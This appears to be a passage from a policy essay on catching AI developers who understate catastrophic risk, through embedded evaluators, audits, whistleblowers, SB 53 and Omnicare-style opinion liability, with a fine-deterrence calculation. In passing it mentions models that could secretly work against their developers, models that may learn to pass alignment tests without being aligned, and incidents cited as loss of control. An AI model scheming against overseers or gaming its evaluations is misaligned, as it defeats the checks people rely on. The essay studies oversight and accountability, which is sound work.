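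Anthropic's reports do not always get an outside review. Since April 2026, Anthropic (2026) has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request one and to approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review when the August report came out.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced wider access for METR, an outside evaluator. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

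Other reviewers have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic therefore has the tightest control over publication for the chapter that covers the missing filters.

OpenAI followed in November, signing agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the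 internals of models during training. OpenAI offered access to model versions, source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible.

Critics compared this with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team, and that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

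These details matter a lot for detecting shading, because the best evidence of what a company's staff believed would be internal messages, drafts and private conversations. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This would deter most people who wanted to report an understated estimate.

Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from its conversations with employees. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer says that her team privately put a risk at 1 in 1,000 before the company published 1 in 10,000. To use this, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm its own understatement, or would have to find a document showing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo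 could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR a better chance of finding this kind of evidence. But it excludes legally privileged material, which could matter because a company's lawyers may advise on how to word a risk rating. Anthropic also gave the model that reviewed its August report access to staff messages, where the model presumably found the dispute over the rating. The model is an unusual assessor because Anthropic built it and it was reviewing claims about models like itself. Its review took only 24 minutes, but it found that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had redacted an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms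 and called them fair.

### Checking claims or publishing evidence

All of these arrangements assume that developers make claims worth checking, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned to do well on those tests.

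Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can so that readers can form their own views. She expects three benefits. Developers would learn from each other's safety work, which competition and legal worries make hard to share in private. Outside scientists, who stand to gain less from rapid development, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

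The survey of 16 staff supports her argument. Even if an auditor had verified that 15 people gave an answer below 50%, the "very low" rating would have been no better founded, because that was the lowest answer the form offered. Anyone could have seen this if Anthropic had published the questions.

For the thresholds described at the start, Cotra's proposal would replace a test of belief with a test of evidence. This suits a field in which even developers may have no settled risk estimate to report.

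Published evidence can still mislead if the developer chose which tests to run or which results to release, so someone with inside access has to check that the record is complete. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will prevent full openness, and notes that even METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its investigation of an OpenAI incident. Readers have to trust the investigators about whatever they leave out.

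Many claims in a risk report are also precise enough to check, such as whether the filters were on or whether all 16 people answered the question. METR's scrutiny of the wording led it to expect a correction from Anthropic, and in its 2025 review the number of significant issues fell from six to three as Anthropic revised its text. Verification can thus make vague claims more exact, and a legal penalty for dishonesty needs a definite statement that somebody can show to be false. Verification also reveals whether a company's public estimate differs from the one it uses in private, which published test results can't do.

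### Legal penalties for false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most direct rule. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

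A developer must meet both conditions to use this exception. If it reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 while believing the risk is 1 in 1,000, it fails the first, even if other experts would find its figure reasonable. It fails the second if it sincerely believes a figure that no careful assessor would accept. Because the law tests evidence as well as belief, ignorance protects developers less than it protects prison officials, who are judged only on what they believed. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons would probably have met the first condition. It is harder to say whether the rating met the second, since it overlooked platforms with 50,000 users.

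The attorney general must first show that a statement was false or misleading, which is difficult when the developer rates the risk in words. A court could compare a published estimate of 1 in 10,000 with an estimate of 1 in 1,000 in an internal memo, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is "very low". A state that wants to deter developers from understating risk should therefore require probabilities, or at least require developers to define the terms they use.

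New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also lets the state sue over false statements. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An auditor who saw drafts and internal estimates could compare them with what the company published, but one who saw only the final documents and test results would, like the assessors at OpenAI, learn little about what the company believed.

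Employees may be the most likely source of proof. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or their superiors. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff in other roles must rely on more general whistleblower laws. METR took a milder approach in 2025, asking Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. The weakness of this approach is that the company answered on its employees' behalf.

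### When an opinion is a lie

US securities law has a more developed way to decide whether a stated opinion was honest. Omnicare, a supplier of medicines to nursing homes, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later alleged that some payments under those contracts were kickbacks, and investors sued. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

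The Court described three ways an opinion can still create liability. The speaker might not believe it. The statement might include a false fact, such as a claim about the evidence behind the opinion. Or the speaker might omit facts about how it formed the opinion, misleading a reasonable investor about its basis. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

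The same three questions would work well for risk reports. Suppose a developer writes "we believe the risk is very low, and none of the staff we surveyed disagreed". An investigator can ask whether the company's leaders believed it, whether any of the staff did disagree, and whether readers would have expected a survey that allowed answers below 50%. The last two questions can be answered without establishing what the leaders believed, and they cover many of the methodological choices that can lower an estimate without anyone lying.

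The Court also limited the duty to disclose. A company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. A developer could similarly leave out a lone dissenter, but a reader would be more likely to want to know that a rating had divided its senior staff.

Investors who sue can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which is more than any of the embedded assessors can do. Their losses can also run into billions of dollars. But this law protects people who buy securities, so a risk that would fall on the public may never give rise to a claim if investors don't expect it to affect the share price.

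### How the fines compare with a release

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws place their strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Suppose a new model would raise the revenue of a developer just above that line by 10%, and an honest risk rating would delay the model's release by a month. Understating the risk would then be worth about $4.2 million. California's maximum fine for one false statement is less than a quarter of this, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were only 1 in 20, the penalty would have to exceed $83 million to deter it. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same delay would cost about $420 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $8.3 billion at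 the same odds.

If whistleblowers and audits raised the chance of exposure to 1 in 4, the break-even penalty would be about $17 million for the smaller developer and about $1.7 billion for the larger one. A state could also treat each false statement as a separate violation, but deterring even the smaller developer would take 17 violations at California's maximum fine.

Besides fines, a developer risks losing customers, staff and the trust of regulators, and a state can bring other kinds of lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Incidents like these are easier to prove than a company's beliefs, because a court can establish them from records.
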